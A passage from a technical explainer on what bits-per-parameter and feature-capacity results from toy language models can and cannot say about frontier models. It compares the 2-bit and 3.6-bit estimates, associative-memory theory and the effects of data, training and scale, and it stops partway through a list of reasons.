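# What capacity results from toy models can and cannot say about frontier language models

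## What is a capacity result, and what does applying one to a large model assume?

A capacity result is a figure for how much a neural network of a given size can hold. It may measure how much training data the network can memorize, how many properties of a text one layer can represent at a time, or how many items the network can look up on request. Researchers mostly obtain these figures from toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data whose true structure the researchers know in advance. Other people then apply the figures to frontier models, the most capable large language models at a given time, which are trained on trillions of words and word fragments.

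The best-known case concerns parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network that are set by training. In *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), researchers at Meta, Google DeepMind, Cornell University and NVIDIA trained small transformers (the design behind almost all current language models) on random strings and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The news site VentureBeat, in *How much information do LLMs really memorize?*, called this a "fixed memorization capacity" and calculated that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. The general inference is that because small transformers store about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with N parameters stores 3.6N bits, which is 450 gigabytes for a trillion parameters.

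The arithmetic is fine, but the conclusion needs several premises that usually go unstated:

- The rate that researchers measured on random strings also holds for ordinary text.
- The developers of the large model trained it long enough, and on enough repetitions, to fill its parameters.
- The rate stays the same from the sizes in the experiment up to N.
- A model that can store this much does store this much.
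- No better training method would store more. (Only people who use the figure as a ceiling need this one, but many do.)

VentureBeat's example already relies on the premise about size. The article attributes the 3.6 figure to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the paper's abstract connects that range with scaling laws for membership inference, the task of guessing whether a given text was in the training data.

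### Parameters, activations, bits and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which uses its parameters to compute a new list from the old one. The numbers in the list are called activations, and the length of the list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A result about bits per parameter concerns what a network retains from training, so it can't be converted to or from a result about features per layer, which concerns what the network can represent while it processes one passage.

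A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A token picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, and a string of 64 such tokens carries 704. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) uses strings of this kind. Researchers measure how much a network has stored by comparing the bits needed to write down the strings from scratch with the bits needed when the network's predictions are available. They count the saving as memorised. A network can only produce a saving on random strings by memorising them, whereas a network that has learned English can predict a good part of a sentence it never saw. The measurement is clean because the experimenter knows the training distribution, meaning the process that generates the training data and determines how often each thing appears, but nobody can write down that process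 for the web.

"Feature" is the hardest of these words to define. It means a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take each feature to be a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, so it excludes anything a protein-folding network may have discovered that chemists have not. They worked with the third, in which a feature is a property that would reliably have its own neuron (a single entry in a layer's list of activations) in a sufficiently large network. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and they did not want to commit to it.

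This difficulty doesn't arise in a toy model, because the input is a list of numbers and the experimenter defines each number as a feature. Anyone who wants to count the features of a frontier model still faces the full difficulty.

### Can, at most, and actually does

People state capacity results in three different strengths, often without noticing which one they are using.

A feasibility claim is a claim that a network can do something under some conditions, and a single successful run is enough to establish it. For example, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them, and it worked when each feature was absent from 90 per cent of the inputs. The network used superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes some interference, the error that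 one active feature introduces into the reading of another.

A capacity claim is about the most that a network of a given size can store, represent or recall. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on made-up biographies and concluded that language models "can and only can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter". Successful training runs support the claim that models can store this much, but showing that they can't store more requires either a proof or a search wide enough that it probably would have found a better method.

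A prevalence claim is about how much or how often trained models actually do the thing. *Representational Capacity* (2026) makes both a capacity claim and a prevalence claim. Its capacity claim, calculated from the angles between directions in existing language models, is that the one with the most room could hold as many as 10 to 100 billion features. Its prevalence claim is that the models do not fully use the extra room that slightly looser angles would give them.

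If a trained model does something, then it can do it, so evidence of what trained models do is also evidence of what is feasible. But showing that something is feasible doesn't show that trained models do it. Similarly, a capacity result gives the most a model can store, not how much a trained model has stored. The claim "A model with N parameters stores 3.6N bits" confuses the two, because 3.6N bits is the capacity and the model may store less.

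### Measured plateaus and proved bounds

A proved upper bound holds for every training method, including untried ones. The simplest such bound comes from counting. A network with P parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, has 2^(8P) possible settings. Suppose the training data consist of N facts, each picked at random from T possible values. There are then T^N possible sets of facts, and a network that recalls its facts perfectly must end up in a different setting for each set. So 8P must be at least N log₂ T, which means the network can hold at most 8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a more general version that also covers imperfect recall.

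Experimenters measure a plateau by training networks of several sizes on more and more data until the amount stored stops rising. In Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiment, the best networks reached 2 bits per parameter and none went above 2.3. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits afterwards made a negligible difference, so the plateau is about a quarter of the proved ceiling of 8 bits per parameter. They argue that longer training would probably not raise it. That may well be right for their procedure, but the counting argument doesn't rule out a different procedure that stores more, so the plateau is a lower bound on what is possible.

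Plateaus can move, sometimes for trivial reasons. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measures how much an adapter, a small set of new parameters trained on top of a frozen model, can store. On a frozen model with random weights, the figure was 0.71 bits per trainable parameter. When the experimenters added one more trainable number, which rescaled the model's output scores, the figure rose to 3.23. The scale of the frozen output layer had been the main limit, so 0.71 understated the adapter's capacity by a factor of more than four.

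Measured capacity also depends on the network and task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits a line to the maximum storage of six model sizes from another transformer family, using random labels as the data, and gets about 0.78 bits per parameter. Both the networks and the task differ from those behind the 3.6 figure, so it is hard to attribute the difference to one cause. But the 3.6 figure does not hold for every transformer and every kind of random data.

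A proof can also give a capacity far above what training achieves. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato (2025) that a transformer needs only about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to memorise N sequences with one label each. The number of labels per parameter therefore grows without limit as N grows. This does not contradict the counting argument, because each parameter must then have a great many digits. The theorem shows that suitable parameter settings exist, but it does not predict what gradient training (the standard method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error) will find on a fixed budget.

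So the 3.6 figure is a lower bound on capacity for this procedure and this data. VentureBeat suggested that the finding may ease concerns about memorised copyrighted text, but that would require an upper bound.

### Four groups of transfer assumptions

A transfer assumption is a premise that must be true of the large model for a toy model's result to apply to it. The transfer assumptions that matter for capacity are about the data distribution, how sparse and independent the features are, training, and scale.

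Synthetic data differ from web text in what there is to learn and in how much of it is worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one such difference by mixing their biographies with junk text while keeping the networks and facts the same. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, although the network still saw each useful fact 100 times. When they put a special marker before the useful passages, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. Feature experiments also involve choices about the data distribution. Elhage and colleagues let the strength of an active feature vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and they say this choice was arbitrary and that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

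Sparsity means that only a few of all the possible features are active in any one input. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows how sparsity affects the width a layer needs, using a version of the 2022 toy model where every feature is equally important. The network represents every feature once the layer exceeds a critical width, but in a narrower layer it leaves some out altogether, even when all of them are equally common. The critical width grows roughly as k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the average number active. By this formula, going from 50 to 100 active features out of 10,000 raises the critical width by about three quarters. Moderately uneven feature frequencies raise it further, and frequencies in language are very uneven.

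Guo and colleagues also keep their features independent, so the presence of one does not change the probability of another. In real text, features often occur together, as when a passage about a trial mentions judges, lawyers and verdicts. Elhage and colleagues listed the effect of dependence between features as an open question.

The training assumptions concern repetition, budget and convergence. Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. In a frontier model's training data, the number of appearances varies from fact to fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, presents the capital of the United States a million times, and most facts about most people must appear far less often.

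Stopping training early also distorts capacity estimates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* describes a 2024 experiment whose results implied that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts. The experimenters trained their networks for 50 to 200 passes over the data, but their own analysis indicated that recall kept improving up to 1,000 passes. The trillion-parameter estimate may therefore be too high, by an unknown factor.

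These assumptions interact, so it is hard to correct for them one at a time. For instance, the loss from junk text was 20-fold at 100 exposures of the useful facts but only 1.3-fold at 1,000.

People most readily assume that a capacity result holds at larger scales. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. They state that a sufficiently trained model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. That model would be 14 times the size of the largest network they trained, and a model with a trillion parameters would be 2,000 times the size. The number of bits stored per parameter stayed flat over the 500-fold range they tested, which is real evidence for extrapolating some distance, though how far is less clear. For features, the pattern may change with size.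 *Representational Capacity* finds that directions in larger models are closer to perpendicular than those in smaller models, which leaves less room for features than the extra width alone would suggest. It offers several possible explanations and does not settle on one.

### Why researchers use toy models anyway

Applying toy-model results to frontier models requires many assumptions, but measuring frontier models directly is also hard because nobody knows the right answer to check a measurement against. Elhage and colleagues explain that superposition is hard to study in real models because there is no ground truth for what the features are. They could study it in their toy models because they knew the features.

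Benchmark scores don't measure how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of Meta's LLaMA models. The version with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6 per cent on a benchmark of world knowledge, and the version with 7 billion scored 48.9. We can't conclude from these scores that a tenfold increase in size raises capacity by only 30 per cent, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a benchmark point represents. Comparing models from different families also mixes the effects of training data and architecture with those of size. And a model may have seen the benchmark questions in training, which can't happen with biographies that the experimenter has just invented.

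Capacity results also use random data for a mathematical reason. No lower bound on the number of parameters exists for one fixed dataset, because an engineer could build that dataset into the network's design and leave no trainable parameters. The parameters must store the information only when the dataset is drawn at random from many possibilities. The proofs therefore need a known distribution over datasets, which synthetic data provide.

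In a toy model, an experimenter can also change the sparsity, the number of exposures, or the share of junk data while holding everything else fixed, which is how the dependencies above were found. This makes toy models useful for identifying which variables matter. Whether the constants they yield also hold for large models is a separate question.

### What the 2022 authors said about generalising

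After listing what their toy models had demonstrated, Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later in the paper, they said that superposition itself was likely to generalise, as was the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less certain about the learning dynamics and the geometry, meaning the pentagons, tetrahedrons and other regular shapes into which the features settled. They found the geometric results almost "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that these were partly a quirk of the toy model.

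The authors were optimistic because the toy model matched earlier observations of real networks, which contain neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of such neurons rises in the later layers, where one would expect features to be rarer, and the toy model predicts more superposition for rarer features. These matches make it more plausible that superposition occurs in real networks, but they are qualitative, and the authors knew of the observations beforehand. They do not support any particular number of features per dimension.

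Comments that outside researchers contributed to the paper also indicate that the effect is robust but that its exact extent depends on a design choice. Several groups easily reproduced the basic results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, added that the boundaries between superposition and no superposition looked quite different with a different activation function, the simple non-linear step a network applies to its activations.

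Elhage and colleagues ended their paper with open questions, including how realistic the toy models are and how anyone could tell. They said the two most important properties to estimate in real models are how sparse the features are and how much each one matters to the model's performance. The experimenter sets both by hand in the toy model.

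## How many bits does each parameter of a small model store?

Most of the quoted bits-per-parameter figures come from two experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts about invented people and found 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, counted random strings and found about 3.6. Both groups trained small networks of the GPT-2 design, but the two figures aren't estimates of the same constant because the groups counted different things.

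### Counting facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li define a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). A program invents many people, picks their attributes at random and writes a short English biography of each. Every value comes from a list of known length, so we can calculate how much information a biography contains. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), which takes 16.0 bits. The birth city is one of 200 (7.6 bits), the university one of 300 (8.2), the major one of 100 (6.6) and the employer one of 263 (8.0). Gender adds 1 bit, for a total of 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds no information.

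Each attribute has 50 sentence templates, and the program picks new templates and a new sentence order each time a person appears. A network shown a person 1,000 times is therefore trained on 1,000 different biographies containing the same facts.

The network's loss shows how much it has learned. Before each token, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. If it gives the right birth city a probability of 1/200, it is only guessing. Its loss is then 7.6 bits, and it has learned nothing about that city. If it gives the right city a probability of 1, its loss is zero and it has learned all 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on names and values and ignore filler such as "She spent her early years in". Their capacity ratio is

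R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − value loss)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), log₂ S₀ is the 47.6 bits of attributes, and P is the number of parameters. The losses are averages per person.

The top line of this formula comes from the paper's bit-complexity lower bound, the general version of the counting argument. A network that scores 50 million bits needs at least about 2^(50 million) possible settings of its parameters. The full theorem has a third term for learning the lists of possible values. The biography formula omits this term and treats lists such as the 300 university names as given, so it slightly undercounts the bits.

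For example, take 1 million people and a network with 25 million parameters. Even a perfect network can't predict which person the next biography will be about, so the lowest possible name loss is log₂ of 1 million, or 19.9 bits. Suppose the network reaches that loss on names and loses 5 bits per person on the attributes. Since log₂ N₀ is 27.3, it has learned about 7.3 bits per name, along with 42.6 of the 47.6 bits of attributes per person. That makes 49.9 bits per person, or 49.9 million bits in all, which is 2.0 bits per parameter.

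With 1,000 exposures, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter at every size tested, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Networks learned nearly everything when the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li searched less thoroughly with datasets of 2 million people or more, training only one network size per dataset, chosen so that storing all the data would take about 2 bits per parameter.

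They also varied the data. The peak was slightly below 2 bits per parameter whether each person had a single fixed biography or 40 versions written by the language model LLaMA 2. It was at least 2 on a more artificial dataset of random ID codes, with 1 to 50 attributes and 10 to 10,000 possible values. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) later reused the biographies to compare networks that pass text through the same layers several times.

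The ratio also depends on which parameters one counts. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent tokens) of tokens that never occur in the biographies, which reduces the count for GPT-2 small from the usual 124 million to 88 million. Counting all 124 million would lower the ratio by about 30 per cent.

### Architecture, quantization and mixture-of-experts

Allen-Zhu and Li then kept the biographies the same and changed the network. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts network replaces each MLP layer with many small ones and uses one or two of them per token. Quantization rounds the trained parameters to fewer bits.

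| Network | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 2 bits per parameter | about 1 |
| LLaMA and Mistral designs | about the same as GPT-2 | up to 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 without MLP layers | about the same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 rounded to 8 bits (int8) | about the same | – |
| GPT-2 rounded to 4 bits (int4) | about 0.7 | – |

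The mixture-of-experts result is perhaps the most surprising, because the network uses only 8.8 per cent of its parameters on any one token but loses less than a quarter of its capacity. Capacity therefore depends mainly on the total number of parameters, not on how many are active at a time.

The 4-bit result is less secure. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) repeated the biography test on networks with up to 47 million parameters. The 16-bit networks stored 1.72 bits per parameter at a nominal size of 25 million and 1.62 at 50 million. If we leave out the embeddings and the output layer, these become 1.97 and 1.79, so the original result roughly replicates. Rounding to 8 bits was again harmless, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.12 to 0.17 bits per parameter, depending on the method, far below 0.7.

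They also trained networks with 4-bit weights from the start, and these stored 1.0 to 1.2 bits per parameter. Most of the lost capacity therefore comes from rounding a network that was trained without rounding, as Allen-Zhu and Li had suspected. The 0.7-bit figure describes one rounding package applied to one set of networks, and 4-bit weights can hold more.

### Compressing random strings

Morris and colleagues started from a different problem, which was how to distinguish memorization from generalization. If a model's training data include the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer, and the model later answers correctly, it may have memorised the example or it may be able to calculate. Morris and colleagues use "unintended memorization" for the information a model holds about its particular dataset, and "generalization" for the information it holds about the process that generated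 the data.

Morris and colleagues separate the two by compression. They define a text's unintended memorization as the number of bits needed to encode it using only a reference model that represents the general process, minus the number needed when the trained model is available too. In theory, these numbers are the lengths of the shortest possible descriptions. No program can compute those in general, so they use arithmetic coding, a compression method whose code length is almost exactly the model's loss. Their estimate is therefore also one loss subtracted from another.

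With real text, the estimate depends on the choice of reference model. To avoid this, they trained networks on tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. These data contain no patterns to generalise, and the correct reference is known exactly. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) measures capacity similarly, as the entropy of the training sequence minus the uncertainty that remains after training.

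The networks had between 1 and 8 layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings. The networks memorised small datasets completely. A network's measured capacity is the highest total it stored at any dataset size.

A network with 6.86 million parameters has a reported capacity of 25.1 million bits. Each string has 64 tokens of 11 bits, or 704 bits, so a dataset of 65,536 strings contains 46.1 million bits. A network filled to capacity would let us write the dataset down in 21.0 million bits, or about 5 bits per token instead of 11. Dividing the 25.1 million bits saved by 6.86 million parameters gives about 3.7 bits per parameter (the reported figure is 3.65).

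Their results for 16 network shapes are below. In each cell, the left figure is for training in 16-bit precision and the right figure is for 32-bit.

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 / 4.23 | 3.74 / 3.92 | 3.61 / 3.65 | 2.88 / 3.12 |
| 2 | 3.56 / 4.16 | 3.94 / 4.08 | 3.89 / 3.99 | 3.66 / 4.01 |
| 4 | 3.37 / 3.92 | 3.39 / 3.98 | 3.53 / 3.78 | 3.51 / 3.68 |
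| 8 | 2.86 / 3.02 | 3.19 / 3.83 | 3.49 / 3.89 | 3.65 / 3.96 |

Morris and colleagues write that their models "consistently memorize between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter". The average for 16-bit training, 3.51, falls in that range, but only three of the 16 individual figures do, and the full set runs from 2.86 to 3.94. The lowest figures come from the narrowest eight-layer network and the widest single-layer one, so shape seems to matter at these sizes. The headline figure of 3.6 comes from fitting a line to capacity against parameter count, which gives 3.64.

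Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a gain of 9 per cent. The networks evidently use few of the extra bits for storage, which fits the finding that rounding to 8 bits barely reduces capacity.

Morris and colleagues checked the fitted line by using it to predict how much one model design would memorise at other string lengths and vocabulary sizes. The predictions were off by less than 2 per cent on average. This is good evidence that the rate is stable for uniform random tokens, but the check didn't cover any other kind of data.

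### Why 2 and 3.6 are not rival estimates

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is not a refinement of the earlier 2, because the two experiments trained networks on different material and so did not measure the same thing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a refinement and combines the two figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues encourage this reading by calling their result "a slightly larger estimate" than Allen-Zhu and Li's.

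The formulas are not the main source of the difference. Suppose we apply Morris and colleagues' definition to the biographies, using the program that writes them as the reference. The program contains the lists of cities and the sentence templates but doesn't specify where Anya was born. Everything the network has stored about Anya then counts as unintended memorization, and the total is almost the same as the numerator of Allen-Zhu and Li's formula.

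The tasks differ in what the network has to do. It only needs to continue one fixed sequence to memorise a random string, but to learn a biography it has to model English sentences and produce the right city after the right name, whatever the wording and order.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether their networks could use the facts. They fine-tuned each network on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. Accuracy was close to what the network achieved when completing the original biographies, though lower by a factor of about 1.2 for networks right at the limit of their capacity. There is no equivalent test for a random string, because one can only ask how it continues. A high ratio doesn't guarantee usable facts. When each person had one fixed biography, the ratio was still almost 2, but the networks could answer almost none of the questions.

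Training length differs too. In a million steps of 2,048 strings, each string in a dataset of 65,536 appears about 31,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were trained on each fact 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li think more training would not help much, but this difference makes it hard to say how much of the gap comes from the data.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar came closest to a direct comparison, because they scored the same biography networks with both methods. At full precision, an estimator modelled on Morris and colleagues' gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter at nominal sizes of 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 at 50 million. The biography formula gave 1.72 at 25 million and 1.62 at 50 million, so the two methods can give very different results even when the weights are identical.

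They suggest that the extra bits are information about individuals beyond the six attributes. Another possible cause is the estimator's baseline, which is the network's loss on people it wasn't trained on. A trained network often makes confident but wrong predictions about these people, so its loss is higher than if it had given every option equal probability. This makes the baseline too high, which inflates the apparent memorization. Paudel and Sheshappanavar cap the baseline for this reason, but the cap may not remove the whole effect. Random strings don't have this problem because their baseline is exact.

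Which figure to use depends on the kind of data being stored. For a network with 10 million parameters, a rough estimate would use 2 bits per parameter for how many biography-style facts it can learn and 3.6 for how much random data it can memorise.

### What theory says about storing facts

Theorists have asked why storage should be proportional to the number of parameters. They mostly study associative memories, which store pairs such as a country and its capital in a matrix of weights. Each country gets a random vector v of length d, and each capital gets a random vector u. To look up France, we multiply its vector by the d × d matrix W and choose the capital whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

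Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse a simple way to build W, which is to add together, for all pairs, the d × d tables of products between the entries of u and those of v. Looking up France then gives the vector for Paris plus interference from every other pair. They prove that this matrix can recall n pairs correctly as long as d² is larger than n times some power of log n. The vectors must be allowed to overlap, so this is superposition again, but in the weights. With strictly perpendicular vectors, the limit is only d pairs.

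Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, showed that when n is large, some matrix W recalls every pair if d² is above 2n ln n, and none does if d² is below it. They explain this threshold by scaling the matrix so that the right answer scores about 1. Each wrong answer then has a random score of typical size √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times that. The right answer wins only if that largest score is less than 1, which gives d² > 2n ln n. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold using methods from statistical physics.

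We can convert this limit into bits. Choosing one of n answers takes log₂ n bits, so n pairs contain about n log₂ n bits. At the threshold, n ln n is half of d², which gives 0.72 bits per weight. This figure doesn't depend on n because, as the number of possible answers grows, the matrix stores fewer facts per weight but each fact contains more bits. This may partly explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's ratio held when they varied the number of possible values.

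The 0.72 can't be compared directly with 2, though. It leaves out the vectors for countries and capitals, which are fixed and random here but adjusted during training in a language model. It also depends on the shape of the memory. Giorlandino and colleagues study matrices built by multiplying two thinner ones. When the inner width is a quarter of d, such a matrix takes half as many weights as a full d-by-d matrix and, by their threshold, can store about 0.9 bits per weight.

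Measured capacity depends even more on the definition of success. With vectors of length 1,000, the limit for exact recall is about 47,000 pairs. Barnfield and colleagues also study a looser goal, in which the right answer only has to rank near the top. Their formula implies that the same matrix could rank the right answer in the top 1 per cent for all but a vanishing share of about 123,000 pairs. The biography formula also counts partial knowledge, so its 2 bits do not all represent facts that the network would state correctly.

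For transformers, theory shows how storage capacity scales with the number of parameters, but not how many bits each parameter stores. Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its parameter count, and can store them in either layer. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that networks without MLP layers still reach 2 bits per parameter. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that it does in some cases, with one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent reaching the best possible scaling in part of the range tested.

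### "Can and only can"

Allen-Zhu and Li claim that language models "can and only can" store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The evidence is solid that small networks can store this much when the facts are of the kind tested. The claim that they can store no more is an upper bound, and a plateau in measured capacity is not enough to establish it.

Barnfield and colleagues prove a limit on how many pairs a single matrix can store, and it holds for every W, including one chosen with full knowledge of the pairs. Experiments with only one method of choosing W could have set the limit too low. For example, in simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues, matrices built by adding up tables store substantially fewer pairs than trained ones.

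Nobody has proved that transformers can store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The evidence supports that limit for facts in biography-like text, learned by standard training with up to 1,000 exposures, although some networks reached 2.3. The limit does not hold for information in general, because Morris and colleagues stored about 3.6 bits per parameter in networks of the same family.

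The training schedule can also move a plateau. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained networks whose main weights could take only three values. With the usual learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the training steps, these networks stored 0.155 bits per parameter at a nominal 25 million parameters. Keeping the steps large until the last tenth of training raised this to 0.412. The change made little difference at full precision, so it doesn't show that 2 bits per parameter is too low. But a researcher who had tried only the usual schedule might have blamed the three-valued weights for a limit that came mostly from the training.

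Morris and colleagues' figure has a similar gap between definition and measurement. They define capacity as the maximum over all data distributions, but they estimated it only on uniform random tokens. Another distribution might give a higher figure, so theirs is only a lower bound, as they acknowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they claim to have measured "a clear upper-bound".

It is hard to guess which data a network will store efficiently. Paudel and Sheshappanavar replaced the biographies with records of six random symbols, each from a list of 256, and kept the amount of information per parameter the same. These records look much like Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset of random ID codes, on which networks reached at least 2 bits per parameter. But the full-precision network trained on the new records ended with 0.11 bits per parameter, or 0.27 with the other schedule, and Paudel and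 Sheshappanavar say they do not know why.

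## Does the storage rate hold for models trained on web text?

The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures come from networks trained on data in which every fact or string appeared equally often and at least hundreds of times. The data contained almost no irrelevant text and little or nothing to generalise. Web text has none of these properties. When experimenters change one property at a time, networks usually store less, and in some cases almost nothing.

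### Fewer exposures and more junk

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of exposures and the share of junk text in their experiments. The table applies their results to a model with 7 billion parameters. In every row that includes junk text, it makes up seven-eighths of the training tokens.

| Training data | Exposures of each fact | Bits per parameter | Bits in a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
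| Facts only | 1,000 | 2 | 14 billion |
| Facts only | 100 | 1 | 7 billion |
| Facts and junk | 1,000 | about 0.8 | 5.4 billion |
| Facts and junk | 300 | about 0.3 | 2.3 billion |
| Facts and junk | 100 | 0.05 | 0.35 billion |
| Labelled facts and junk | 300 | 1 | 7 billion |
| Labelled facts and junk | 100 | 0.5 | 3.5 billion |
| Facts and repetitive junk | 100 | 1 | 7 billion |

At 100 exposures, junk data cuts the total from 7 billion bits to 0.35 billion, enough for the attributes of about 7 million invented people instead of 147 million. More exposures shrink the loss, but at 1,000 exposures junk data still reduces capacity by a factor of about 2.6 compared with clean data at the same number of exposures. The reported loss is only 1.3-fold because its baseline is clean data at 100 exposures.

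The junk in these experiments consisted of biographies of other invented people, not web text. There were 100 million of these people, so each typically appeared less than once in a training run. When Allen-Zhu and Li drew the junk from only 1,000 people, the loss of capacity disappeared, which shows that the loss doesn't depend only on the share of irrelevant tokens. A network probably learns 1,000 biographies quickly and then has little left to learn from them, whereas new biographies keep changing its parameters.

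The label is the special marker mentioned earlier, much like "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model has to learn on its own during training that the marker signals useful text. Real web pages often carry similar clues about their source, so the unlabelled rows may underestimate the storage rate for models trained on web text.

These experiments support a storage rate only for a specific number of exposures and a specific mix of data, and a model trained on web text has no single value for either.

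### Could a 7-billion-parameter model hold Wikipedia and the textbooks?

Allen-Zhu and Li claim that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This claim relies on the top row of the table and on an estimate of how much knowledge the text contains. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words. For textbooks, they looked up the catalogues of three large publishers, settled on a maximum of 100,000 distinct books, and assumed 160,000 words per book, which gives 16 billion words. They write that they "believe" the combined 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

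This in effect assumes that the text averages less than 0.68 bits of knowledge per word. The paper does not measure that density, but its biographies allow a rough comparison. The example it prints has 54 words and 47.6 bits of attributes, or about 0.88 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia would contain about 4 billion bits, and Wikipedia and the textbooks together about 18 billion, so the model could hold Wikipedia but not both.

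Most prose is probably less dense in facts than a biography that only lists them. Textbooks, however, also explain methods and arguments, which most people would call knowledge but which are hard to write as a name, an attribute and a value. The estimate could well be right for simple facts, but it is a guess about books that the experiments did not test.

The number of exposures is a bigger problem. Repeating 20.5 billion words 1,000 times, even in new wording, would take 20.5 trillion words of training text. For comparison, Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Other web pages repeat well-known facts many times, but not the birthplace of an obscure botanist. The 14 billion bits are therefore an estimate of what a 7-billion-parameter model might hold after a training run designed to fill it with facts, not of what an ordinary model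 of that size has learned from Wikipedia.

### Real facts instead of invented ones

The trillion-parameter estimate for Wikidata mentioned earlier, published the same year, seems to suggest the opposite. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 500 million parameters on a table of facts about real companies, such as their founding dates and legal representatives. They defined a network's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts from which it could reproduce at least 95 per cent exactly.

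Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as it did with invented biographies. A line fitted to networks with up to 38 million parameters, not counting embeddings, also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. The networks could recall almost nothing accurately after fewer than 35 passes over the data. Lu and colleagues got the trillion-parameter figure by extrapolating from a similar experiment on Wikidata to all 15 billion facts at 100 passes.

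The two estimates don't contradict each other, because Wikidata is much larger than the collection that Allen-Zhu and Li had in mind. A model that stores 14 billion bits would have less than one bit for each Wikidata fact. If each fact carries 16 bits, like a birth date in the biographies, storing Wikidata would take 240 billion parameters at 1 bit per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li's rate for 100 exposures. Lu and colleagues' figure is about four times higher. Part of the gap may come from their stricter test, which doesn't count partial knowledge, but the size of the gap also depends on the 16 bits, which are only an illustration.

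Their experiments support a rate in facts per parameter for networks that train on nothing but facts. They also identified several reasons why the rate might be worse in ordinary training:

- Facts stated in opposite directions took up separate space. Learning to name a company's representative and learning to name the representative's company used about as much capacity as learning unrelated facts. Web text often states facts in both directions.
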